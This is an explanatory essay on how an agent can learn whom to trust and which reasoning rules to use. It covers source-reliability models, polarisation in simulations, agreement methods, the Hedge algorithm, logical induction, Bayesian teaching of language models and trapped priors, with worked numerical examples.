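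The simulated agents also take a shortcut that gives early reports too much weight. After each report, they revise their credence in the claim and their trust in the source, then treat the two as independent when the next report comes in, even though the earlier reports have linked them. In the riverbed case, the laboratory is probably good if there was a flood and probably bad if there was a fire.

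Suppose the laboratory's first five results point to a flood and the next five to a fire. Exact reasoning returns the newcomer's confidence in a flood to 0.5. With the shortcut, her confidence reaches 0.99 after the first five results. She then takes the later results mainly as a sign that the laboratory is poor, and finishes at about 0.79. The same ten results in the opposite order would have left her at about 0.21. By the end, her mean trust in the laboratory has fallen to about 0.48, so one more result for a fire would make her slightly *more* confident that there was a flood.

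The same team later gave the task to an agent based on Bovens and Hartmann's model, in which a source is either always right or answers at random. Its accuracy was almost identical. The researchers concluded that neither model enables an agent to estimate a source's reliability from its reports alone and use that estimate to judge them. In the step-by-step version, the order of the reports matters when it shouldn't. In the exact version, the agent's initial trust still influences the result however many reports arrive, as it did with the laboratory's 1,000 samples.

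They also argue that the exact version doesn't really learn about reliability, since it gives the same answer if all the reports arrive at once. This objection seems weaker than the one about dependence on initial trust. Someone learning the bias of a coin also gets the same answer whether she counts the tosses one by one or all together, but she has still learned about the coin.

### Polarisation without bias

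Mistakes of this kind can spread when agents talk to each other. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) simulated groups of up to 100 agents who all started with a credence of 0.5 in the same claim. Agents occasionally got evidence directly from the world, and this evidence was right 55%, 66% or 75% of the time. Once an agent was confident enough, it sometimes told its neighbours whether it thought the claim was true. Each agent had a "shadow" that received the same evidence from the world but never communicated.

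Again, revising trust made little difference to accuracy. Talking to neighbours improved accuracy when the evidence from the world was good, but could reduce it when the evidence was weak. Polarisation changed much more. A group counted as polarised if at least one agent had a credence above 0.999 and another had one below 0.001. This never happened among isolated agents with fixed trust. Either revising trust or communication alone was enough to produce some polarisation, and together they could produce more than the sum of their separate effects. Polarisation also became more common as the network grew, even though each agent kept the same number of neighbours.

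Revising trust drives people's beliefs apart because the same report can move two listeners in opposite directions. If one thinks the source is right 70% of the time and the other thinks 30%, the report moves the first listener's belief in the claim from 0.5 to 0.7 and the second's from 0.5 to 0.3. Agents with fixed trust can't diverge over a single report in this way, but they treat neighbours who echo one another as independent witnesses, so a cluster can become nearly certain of a claim just by repeating it.

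These effects can eventually outweigh the early benefit of revising trust. In the earlier simulations by von Sydow and colleagues, networks of 50 agents that revised their trust approached the truth faster at first than networks with fixed trust. When the evidence was right 66% of the time, the fixed-trust networks later overtook them, because some of the trust-revising networks had split into stable opposing camps.

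One extremist on each side is a low bar for calling a group polarised, but Hahn and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured the widest gap between neighbouring opinions instead. The simulations don't show that the same process divides real societies, but they do make division weaker evidence of bias. In a well-known experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two articles, one suggesting that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Each side found the article it agreed with more convincing, and the two ended further apart. The simulated agents can behave in the same way even though they aim only at accuracy, which weakens the case for treating the result as evidence of motivated reasoning, as many psychologists do. Real readers may be affected by both motivated reasoning and the process that divides the agents.

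### Agreement among sources

An agent can also compare sources with each other. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating how often different doctors make mistakes in a patient's record when nobody knows the correct entry. The method starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority view, and uses it to estimate each doctor's error rates. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the doctors with lower error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

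A simple case shows how this is possible. Suppose the landlord, the woman at the bakery and an old guidebook each answer a long list of yes-or-no questions about the town's history. Half the true answers are "yes", each source is as accurate on those as on the others, and their mistakes are independent. Write +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". For a source with accuracy a, let

c = 2a − 1

so that c is 1 for a perfect source, 0 for a guesser and −1 for one that is always wrong. When two sources agree, the product of their answers is +1, and when they disagree it is −1. The truth has no effect on this product, because two right answers and two wrong answers both make +1. Its average is therefore just the product of the two sources' values of c.

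Suppose the averages are 0.48 for the landlord and the baker, 0.32 for the landlord and the guidebook, and 0.24 for the baker and the guidebook. Then the landlord's c is given by

c² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64,

so c is 0.8. The baker's is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and the guidebook's is 0.32/0.8 = 0.4. Their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%, and the newcomer has found this out without learning a single correct answer. She does need plenty of questions. With only 50, each average would typically be off by about 0.13.

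But 0.64 has two square roots. If the landlord's c is −0.8, the others are −0.6 and −0.4, and the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%. Reversing every source produces the same pattern of agreement, just as the fire explained the laboratory's results as well as the flood did. So she has to assume that the sources are, on the whole, better than chance. This is usually sensible, and Coady gives it some support by arguing that nobody could learn the language of people whose reports never matched the facts. The assumption is less safe when a whole town has inherited the same legend about a subject.

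The method also assumes that nobody copies. Suppose the author of the guidebook simply asked the baker. The two then always agree, so their average product is 1, and each has an average of 0.48 with the landlord. The landlord's c² is now 0.48 × 0.48 / 1, which makes c 0.48 and his accuracy 74%. Partial copying does similar damage:

| How much the guidebook copies from the baker | | Landlord | Baker | Guidebook |
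|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Real accuracy | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| | Estimate | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Half its answers | Real accuracy | 90% | 80% | 75% |
| | Estimate | 78% | 93% | 86% |
| All its answers | Real accuracy | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| | Estimate | 74% | 100% | 100% |

The best source comes out worst, and the newcomer would side against him every time he disagreed with the other two.

With three sources she can't detect this, because she can find three values of c that fit any such averages. A fourth source, such as an annotated map that is right 75% of the time independently of the others, helps a little. If all four sources were independent, multiplying the landlord–baker average by the guidebook–map average would give the same result as multiplying the landlord–map average by the baker–guidebook average. With complete copying, the first product is 0.14 and the second is 0.40,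 so she knows that the sources aren't all independent. But she can't tell which ones share mistakes, because the figures would fit equally well if the baker and the guidebook were both perfect and the landlord and the map shared their mistakes.

To decide between these, she needs to know something about where the reports came from. Scholars who work out which old manuscripts were copied from which look for shared mistakes, because two scribes working independently could both get a word right but are unlikely to make the same odd misspelling.

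People use such information when they are given it. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, had several sources report the same unlikely claim. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, if the claim has a prior of 0.3 and each source has an even chance of being reliable, trust in the first source falls from 0.5 to 0.38 after its report. It rises to 0.53 when a second source independently agrees, and to 0.61 after a third. Participants' ratings also fell and then rose. They fell again when participants learned that the sources had all gone to the same bad school.

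People seem much less likely to look for dependence between sources themselves. In four other experiments, they were as confident in a conclusion when several reports took it from one primary source as when the reports relied on several independent sources. This happened even just after they had said that a consensus from independent sources was more believable.

Another sign that a source is knowledgeable is that it can predict what other sources will say. A doctor can often guess how a patient will explain his symptoms, but the patient can't guess what the doctor will say. A layperson could therefore ask two advisers to predict each other's answers and favour the better predictor. Developers might be able to compare AI models this way on questions whose answers no human can check. But a good car salesman can also predict what his customers believe, even though he may know no more than they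 do about whether a car will last.

### A few facts to start from

These methods all leave the agent with several explanations that fit equally well, and a little outside knowledge can often eliminate the wrong ones. In *Common Sense Reasoning about Source Credibility*, Hu and Ho (2024) model a listener who has eaten broccoli but never avocado, and who hears someone rate how healthy both are. The listener uses the broccoli rating to infer whether the speaker is knowledgeable, wants to be helpful or is promoting something, and interprets the avocado rating accordingly. A key prediction of the model is that a listener can rationally judge credibility only by anchoring it on some shared knowledge (*Common sense reasoning about credibility*, an abstract on the same model).

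A listener who judges speakers by their ratings of a familiar food can be misled if the listener's own experience of that food is unrepresentative. In Hu and Ho's simulations, a listener whose experiences with the food had all been good gave more credibility to a speaker who gave it the top rating, and eventually less to speakers who gave any other rating. A listener with mixed experiences distrusted extreme ratings and preferred moderate ones. So someone who by chance has had only good experiences with a mediocre food will tend to trust enthusiasts more than experts. Hu and Ho tested this only in a model and report no experiment with people.

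A sound anchor can be small. Suppose the newcomer can't tell whether her three historical sources are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time or 10%, 20% and 30%. She finds a dated stone in the churchyard that settles one of the questions, and all three sources had it right. The chance of this is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 if they are good and 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006 if they are bad, so this one stone multiplies the odds that they are good by 84.

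Resolving the case of the copied guidebook takes a few more facts. The agreement method rated the baker as perfect, so a single proven mistake refutes that rating. The baker is wrong on one question in five, so checking ten of her answers has an 89% chance of finding at least one error. The newcomer could test the laboratory by slipping in ten samples whose origin she knows, such as mud from last spring's flood and charcoal from a burned barn. If the laboratory got seven of them right, her credence that a flood destroyed the bridge would rise from 0.70 to about 0.98.

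An anchor can also be a source of known reliability instead of a known fact. Schulz and colleagues showed some participants a second panel whose members they knew were right 75% of the time, which makes each member's c 0.5. If the product of a new source's answers and such a member's answers averages 0.3, the new source's c must be 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which means it is right 80% of the time. The calculation still requires the two sources to make mistakes independently.

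This support depends on how closely the unchecked questions resemble the checked ones, and they often differ. The questions people can check are usually easier. A laboratory that recognises last spring's mud may do badly with mud that has lain under a river for 300 years. A source that knows which answers someone can check also has a reason to be careful about those and careless or dishonest about the rest. The newcomer can reduce these risks by checking hard questions and not telling the source which ones they are. She could also look for cases of intermediate age, such as a mill that burned down 150 years ago according to parish records. If the laboratory does as well on those as on recent samples, she has some reason to trust it on older ones.

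She still trusts her own eyes when she reads the stone and the parish clerk when she reads the records, so she hasn't entirely escaped Alston's circle. But her position is better than Roxanne's. The stone could have contradicted all three sources, and the laboratory could have mistaken the charcoal for mud, whereas Roxanne would have judged her gauge accurate whatever was in the tank.

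## Learning the rules of judgement themselves

The newcomer in the river town learns about the laboratory by slipping samples of known origin into its batch. In doing so, she relies on two rules she already held: that a few test samples are a good way to judge a laboratory, and that a source that has been right so far will go on being right. She doesn't learn from the test whether either rule is sound. Since she could learn so much about her sources from experience, she might hope to learn the rules that way too.

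### Why something has to be built in

David Hume gave the classic reason for doubt in the *Enquiry*, before his chapter on miracles. If the ferry has left on time for a hundred mornings and the newcomer expects it to leave on time tomorrow, she is assuming that the future will resemble the past. She can't get this assumption from logic, because there is no contradiction in a punctual ferry suddenly starting to leave late. Nor can she get it from experience, because the fact that it has held so far is evidence about tomorrow only if she already expects tomorrow to resemble the past. Hume concluded that people make such inferences out of habit.

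In 1996 David Wolpert proved one of several "no free lunch" theorems, which has a similar lesson. A learner faces a finite number of kinds of case, each with a yes-or-no answer. It sees the correct answers for some kinds and is scored only on the others. Every method of learning has an average error of one half across all possible assignments of answers, with each assignment counted equally.

The newcomer could not learn an arbitrary table of open and shut mornings for the same reason. For every table that fits her records and lists an unseen kind of morning as "open", another lists it as "shut", so any prediction is right in half of these tables. A learner who always predicted the opposite of what the pattern suggested would do equally well.

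The theorem depends on the uniform average. Counting every table equally amounts to assuming that a separate coin toss decided each kind of morning, and in such a world the past would be no guide to unseen cases. Hardly anyone believes the actual world is like that, so the theorem doesn't show that all methods are equally good in practice. It does show that a learner who starts with the uniform assumption can't escape it by collecting data, so a preference for simple patterns over random tables has to come from somewhere other than the data.

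The philosopher John Pollock reached a similar conclusion while designing an artificial agent. In *OSCAR*, he argues that an agent needs built-in "inference schemes", ways of reasoning that tend to give true conclusions in its surroundings but don't guarantee them. Without these, he thinks, it couldn't learn any probabilities. His example is a man who discovers that his watch runs three minutes faster than the clock tower. To learn this, the man has to assume that the watch and the clock read what they seem to read, that the clock hasn't jumped while he was looking at his wrist, and that a difference he has found on several days will continue.

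Even after the man has learned a probability, he needs a rule for using it. Suppose he knows that 90% of the town's clocks are accurate. To become confident about the clock in front of him, he has to reason from most clocks to this one, a step philosophers call the statistical syllogism. Pollock points out that this step must be built in too. If the man added it to his knowledge as another fact, he would need a way of applying that fact, much as in Kant's regress of rules.

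### How little is enough

These arguments show that a learner needs a starting point, but it can be very modest. Suppose the newcomer to the town with 20 signs and about a million kinds of morning gives 99% of her credence to the hypothesis that all tables are equally likely. She divides the other 1% equally among the 2²⁰ rules that say the town shuts the bridge whenever at least one sign from a particular set is present. Each rule starts with a credence of about one in 100 million.

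She then sees forty mornings, all of different kinds, and one of the rules fits them all. If the town used a random table, the chance of exactly those forty results would be 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the town follows a simple rule are now more than 10,000 to 1. Her initial 1% was enough, but she needed to start above zero, have that kind of rule on her list, and accept Bayes' rule.

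A starting point can also be open to revision. Pollock's agent begins by trusting its colour vision, then discovers that things look red under red lights whether or not they are red. It learns this partly by using its colour vision on other occasions, and then stops relying on it under red lights. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared this kind of revision to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on the others, and they can never start again in a dry dock.

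Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) describes how such repairs might work. People change a rule if it leads to a conclusion they can't accept, and they give up a conclusion if it breaks a rule they aren't willing to change. The rules and conclusions are justified when they agree with each other, a state John Rawls later named reflective equilibrium. For example, if the newcomer's rule is to believe whoever has been right most often, she could have to rely on the man who says "shut" every morning. She can't accept that, so she changes the rule.

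Agreement between a person's rules and conclusions isn't enough for good judgement, however. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett objected in 1980 that a gambler who thinks black is due after a run of reds may be in equilibrium, because he accepts both the general rule and every conclusion it gives him, even after careful thought. A defender of equilibrium can reply that the gambler would change his mind if he considered more cases or knew more about probability. That may well be true, but then his equilibrium isn't what justifies his rule. The gambler would do better to compare his rule's predictions with those of another rule and count the mistakes each makes.

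### Letting methods compete

The Hedge algorithm does this for any number of rules at once. *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) introduces it with the example of a gambler who keeps losing at the races and decides to let his friends bet for him. He doesn't know which friend is best, so he divides his money among them and changes the shares as the results come in.

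The newcomer could use it to choose among advisers. An adviser can be a person, but it can equally be a method, such as "follow the majority" or "believe whoever was right yesterday". The algorithm goes like this:

1. Give each adviser an equal weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Each morning, pick an adviser at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and follow its advice.
3. Find out how every adviser did, and give each a loss between 0 (right) and 1 (wrong).
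4. Multiply each adviser's weight by e^(−η × loss), rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and repeat from step 2.

The learning rate, η, determines how much she lowers an adviser's weight after a mistake. Suppose there are three advisers, η is 0.5, and only the landlord is wrong this morning. She multiplies his weight of 1/3 by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. After she rescales the weights to add up to 100%, he has 23% and the others have 38% each. His weight can become tiny but never reaches zero, so he can recover if the others start making more mistakes than he does.

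Always following the adviser with the best record so far can fail badly. Suppose two advisers always disagree, and a spiteful bridge-keeper makes the current leader wrong every day. After 10,000 days, someone who always followed the leader would have been wrong 10,000 times, though each adviser was wrong only about 5,000 times. With Hedge, she would expect to be wrong at most about 5,059 times, because the keeper can't know which adviser she will draw, even if he knows her weights.

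That figure comes from a general guarantee, and the proof is short. Keep track of the sum of the weights without rescaling them. Whenever she expects a large loss, most of the weight is on advisers who are about to be wrong, so the sum falls sharply. But the sum can never be smaller than the weight of the best adviser, which falls only when that adviser makes mistakes. So she can't lose much more than the best adviser does. For N advisers and T rounds, the excess is at most

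(ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The first term is the loss from learning slowly, and the second is the loss from overreacting to luck. They are equal when η = √(8 ln N / T), which makes the bound √((T/2) ln N). *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (Neuteboom, 2020) gives the bound in this form. With 100 advisers and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.06 and the excess loss is at most about 152, or 0.015 a round. Freund and Schapire's original bound is looser here, at about 308, but it is much tighter when one adviser is very good. If she knows beforehand that the best adviser will make at most 100 mistakes, their bound is about 35.

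Adding advisers raises the bound slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of their number. A million advisers would raise it only from 152 to 263. She can therefore include many methods that are probably useless in case one of them is good.

Hedge is equivalent to Bayes' rule, with the advisers as hypotheses, when each adviser states a probability, its loss is the logarithmic score, and η is 1. Multiplying an adviser's weight by e^(−loss) then means multiplying it by the probability the adviser gave to what happened. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) accordingly describes the updated weights as a posterior distribution. However, Hedge's guarantee doesn't require any of the hypotheses to be true.

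### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is consistent with Wolpert's theorem, even though it assumes nothing about how the bridge behaves, because it only compares the newcomer with her advisers. If a coin toss had decided how the bridge behaves on each kind of morning, she and all her advisers would be wrong about half the time on mornings of a new kind.

For the same reason, Hedge can't make up for a bad list of advisers. If all 100 advisers say "open" every morning and the bridge is open on 20% of mornings, she will be wrong 80% of the time and still match the best of them. She could add 100 more advisers who always say the opposite of the originals. That would raise the bound only from 152 to 163, and she would soon be right about 80% of the time. But she has to think of doing this, and it wouldn't help if the original advisers were all guessing.

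The guarantee also compares her only with the best single adviser over the whole period. Suppose one adviser is always right for the first 5,000 mornings and always wrong for the next 5,000, while another does the reverse. Hedge quickly settles on the first adviser and keeps following him for nearly all of the second half, because his total record is still better. She is wrong on about half of all mornings, which is as good as either adviser but much worse than switching once. As a remedy, Neuteboom describes starting fresh copies of the algorithm at different times and having another algorithm choose among them. With a suitable schedule, only 14 copies need to be running on the 10,000th morning.

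The third step of the algorithm is also demanding, because she has to learn how every adviser would have done, including the ones she didn't follow. If she gets only selective feedback, she needs a different version that deliberately explores, and the guarantee gets much weaker when there are many advisers.

### A market for mathematical beliefs

So far the newcomer has been uncertain about things she could go and look at. A mathematician can be just as uncertain about something that already follows from what she knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The answer follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so under the laws of probability a perfectly coherent reasoner can't have a credence of 10%. Her credence must be 100% if the digit is a 7 and zero if it isn't. But real reasoners have to form some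 opinion before they finish the calculation.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat credences as prices in a market. A share in a claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a credence of 10% means that the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 10 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems. The traders are computer programs that buy and sell shares. Each must run in polynomial time, which roughly means that its daily computation can't grow too fast as the days pass. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit.

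The traditional betting argument for probability rules out every sure loss, which would require the reasoner to know all of logic. This criterion rules out only exploitation by strategies that someone could feasibly carry out, but it still forces every credence to settle down eventually. If the reasoner's credence in some claim kept swinging below 40% and above 60% forever, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high one, gaining at least 20 cents each time at limited risk. The criterion rules out such a trader, so the swings must stop. A similar argument about patterns shows that if no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the reasoner learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%.

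Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a reasoner is possible by constructing one. Each day it considers a few more trading programs. It gives each a budget that limits its losses, then adds up their trades, with less weight on programs further down the list. Then it sets its prices so that the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. A program that exploits a real pattern makes money and can place larger trades, so the reasoner has to adjust its prices to the pattern. This resembles Hedge, which shifts influence from bad advisers to good ones, but here the competitors include every efficient strategy.

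The reasoner's guarantee applies in the long run, with no usable limit on how long that might be. Suppose a program could calculate, for any provable claim, a deadline after which the reasoner's credence would stay above 99%, and further deadlines for 99.9% and so on. It could then determine whether any claim was provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the reasoner's credence was too low after any deadline. No program can determine this for every claim in a theory that can describe computation, so no program can calculate the deadlines. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Their algorithm also can't decide which questions are worth thinking about.

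### Learning to learn

Animals can improve the way they learn. In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow reported an experiment in which monkeys chose between two objects, one of which had food under it. The food stayed with the same object for several tries, and then Harlow replaced both objects with new ones. With the first few pairs, the monkeys improved slowly. After a few hundred pairs, they still had to guess on the first try but were nearly always right on the second. They had learned to stay with their first choice if it had food under it and to switch if it didn't. Harlow called this learning to learn.

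The rule worked because all the problems had the same structure. A monkey that followed the rule would have done badly if Harlow had started moving the food to the other object after every success. So a learner can learn what to assume about problems by encountering many of them, although it needs some more general ability to notice what they have in common.

Some researchers explain the flexibility of language models in the same way. According to *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a predictor that does as well as possible across a range of tasks also adapts to a new task from that range as quickly as possible on average. Training on a huge variety of text might therefore teach a language model to learn from the examples in its prompt. But language models only partly behave like Bayesian learners. *Everything Is Prediction* notes that the order of the examples affects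 their predictions even where it shouldn't.

### Lessons from an ideal updater

Developers can also try to teach a model how to update its beliefs. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) used a flight recommendation task. In each of five rounds, the model saw three flights that differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommended one, and a simulated user then revealed which flight he preferred. The 624 possible users had different tastes, such as a strong preference for short flights and no interest in price. The researchers measured how often the model picked the user's favourite from new sets of three flights, where guessing would be right 33% of the time.

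A program that applied Bayes' rule, treating all 624 users as equally likely at the start, was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Most language models hardly improved after the first round. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 stayed at 37%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 45% to 51%. Human volunteers rose from 39% to 47%.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models in two ways. Some copies imitated an assistant who always recommended the user's real favourite. Others imitated the Bayesian program, including its mistakes. These are Gemma's scores after five rounds, on flights and on two tasks that it hadn't trained on:

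| Task | Before training | Taught the right answers | Taught the program's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Shopping for real products | 54% | 61% | 73% |

The other two models showed the same order on every task, though the Bayesian teacher raised one model's shopping score by only three points.

A little surprisingly, the Bayesian program is a better teacher than the perfect assistant, even though it makes mistakes. This is probably because the perfect assistant's first recommendation depends on information the model doesn't have. Before the user has chosen anything, nothing in the prompt explains why flight 2 is right, so the example can't teach the model how to get from the evidence to the answer. The Bayesian program's guess is always reasonable given the evidence, which the model has also seen. An agent told to move further towards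 true claims than false ones would also lack the information it needs, because it doesn't yet know which claims are true.

With real people as users, the models trained to imitate the Bayesian program were consistently more accurate than those taught the right answers. At least some of the imitating models also beat the untrained models, which already did well, probably by guessing common tastes such as a liking for cheap flights. The imitating models were even more accurate than the program itself, which assumed that a user's choices always fit his preferences. But flights, hotels and shopping all involve inferring someone's tastes from choices, so the results don't show that the models would better weigh evidence about, for example, the cause of a fever. The researchers didn't train larger models, or models that reason at length before answering.

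Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, looked inside the same models to see whether they had learned more than good habits. Gemma made the same recommendation as the Bayesian program 84% of the time after Bayesian training, compared with 69% after training on the right answers. When the Bayesian-trained model disagreed with the program, it usually leaned towards the program's second choice. The researchers could also read estimates of the user's tastes from the activity in its middle layers, and these were closer to the program's estimates than those from the model trained on right answers. Transferring these internal beliefs to the model trained on right answers raised its agreement with the program, but not to the level of the Bayesian-trained model. The model trained on right answers apparently had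 less accurate beliefs and also made less use of them.

Gemma therefore seems to have learned something like a method of updating, but it learned this from a human-written program that already had one.

### What people think evidence is for

People have to learn that claims can be evaluated. The psychologist Deanna Kuhn describes four stages in learning this. Young children are realists, who treat what someone says as a direct copy of how things are. Absolutists know that a claim can be false, but think the facts or an authority will settle it. Multiplists notice that experts disagree and conclude that claims are opinions, to which everyone has an equal right. Evaluativists agree that people can reasonably differ, but think some views are better supported by argument and evidence.

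At the absolutist stage, the newcomer would try to settle the dispute about the town's first bridge by finding the person who knows. At the multiplist stage, she would say that the flood story is true for the landlord and the fire story for the baker, and she would see no reason to dig up the riverbed. She would have no use for evidence that favours one story without proving it until she reached the evaluativist stage.

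Kuhn and her colleagues measured this in 2000 by describing two people who disagree and asking whether only one of them could be right. If a participant said both could be, the researchers asked whether one view could still be better than the other. People tended to become multiplists about matters of taste first and physical facts last, and to become evaluativists in the opposite order. So the same person can be at different stages on different subjects. Many adults never become evaluativists about some subjects.

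These questions measure what people say about knowledge, which may differ from how they weigh evidence. They can also misclassify a careful thinker. If either a flood or a fire brought down the bridge, only one story is right, and someone who says so may still understand that the evidence is uncertain. Still, a multiplist has little motive to improve her judgement, since she thinks no one's judgement is better than anyone else's.

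### Trapped priors

People sometimes learn the wrong thing from the right evidence. In *Trapped Priors As A Basic Problem Of Rationality* (2021), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander discusses people who are terrified of dogs. They often meet friendly dogs, which ought to reassure them, but come away at least as frightened as before. Alexander argues that experience is already a mixture of sensation and expectation. If the expectation is strong enough, meeting a friendly dog feels like meeting a dangerous one, and the person counts that frightening experience as more evidence that dogs are dangerous.

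A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a man's credence that a dog is dangerous is 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, and the dog behaves in a way that is four times as likely if it is harmless as if it is dangerous. By Bayes' rule his odds should fall to 19 to 4, a credence of 0.83, which is still high enough to make the meeting feel frightening. If he then treats that feeling as new evidence from his senses, he multiplies his original odds by 19/4 and gets about 90 to 1, which raises his credence to 0.99.

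His mistake is to count his prior twice, which is similar to Roxanne's mistake of using the gauge to check itself. On these assumptions, a man who started with odds below 4 to 1 would become less afraid after the same meeting. The man who started at 19 to 1 needs much clearer evidence, such as a sleepy puppy behind a fence at the far end of a park. If that scene is a hundred times more likely with a harmless dog than with a dangerous one, his odds fall to about 3.6 to 1, even though he still counts his prior twice. Because his odds are then below 4 to 1, meeting an ordinary friendly dog would reduce his fear further. Therapists treat phobias in roughly this way, by starting with something the patient can bear.

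Alexander suggests that strong political convictions could work similarly. This explanation is a hypothesis, and the success of gradual exposure doesn't prove it, since exposure may work for other reasons. The phobia also differs from the simpler case of a credence of exactly 0 or 1, which Bayes' rule can never change. The man with the phobia would recover by applying the rule correctly, but he can't separate what he saw from what he expected to see, so knowing the rule may not help him.

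### When old knowledge doesn't transfer

An agent with good rules and no trapped priors can still find most of what it has learned useless. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she couldn't have learned without it. Someone who has tasted avocado, raspberries and milkshakes can probably imagine an avocado and raspberry milkshake, but a colour-blind person can't similarly work out what it is like to see red.

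Paul helped to turn this distinction into something measurable. In Ongchoco, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge*, a simulated agent lives in a flat world, as in Edwin Abbott's novel *Flatland*. It has to identify which of four rectangles is present, and because it sees every shape from the side as a line, it learns to walk around them. The researchers then moved it either to a larger flat world or to a world with a third dimension, where it could jump up and look down on the shape. They measured how long the agent's computer took to work out a good strategy. For comparison, they ran an agent whose old strategy they had scrambled, so that it had the same amount of stored information but none of it was useful. These are the averages over 1,000 runs:

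| New world | With the old strategy | With a scrambled strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Larger flat world | 8.35 seconds | 73.05 seconds |
| World with a third dimension | 6.70 seconds | 6.78 seconds |

The agent's knowledge of flat shapes saved it nearly nine-tenths of the work in the larger flat world and almost none in the world with a third dimension. The third dimension made the task so easy that walking around things no longer mattered, which may partly explain why the old strategy didn't help. A new kind of experience that left the task difficult would be a better test of how much knowledge carries over.

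The agent also kept two abilities that the table doesn't show, because the researchers had built them in. In both new worlds it updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule and used the same procedure to search for a strategy. It lost the benefit of its strategy for flat shapes but could still learn a new one.
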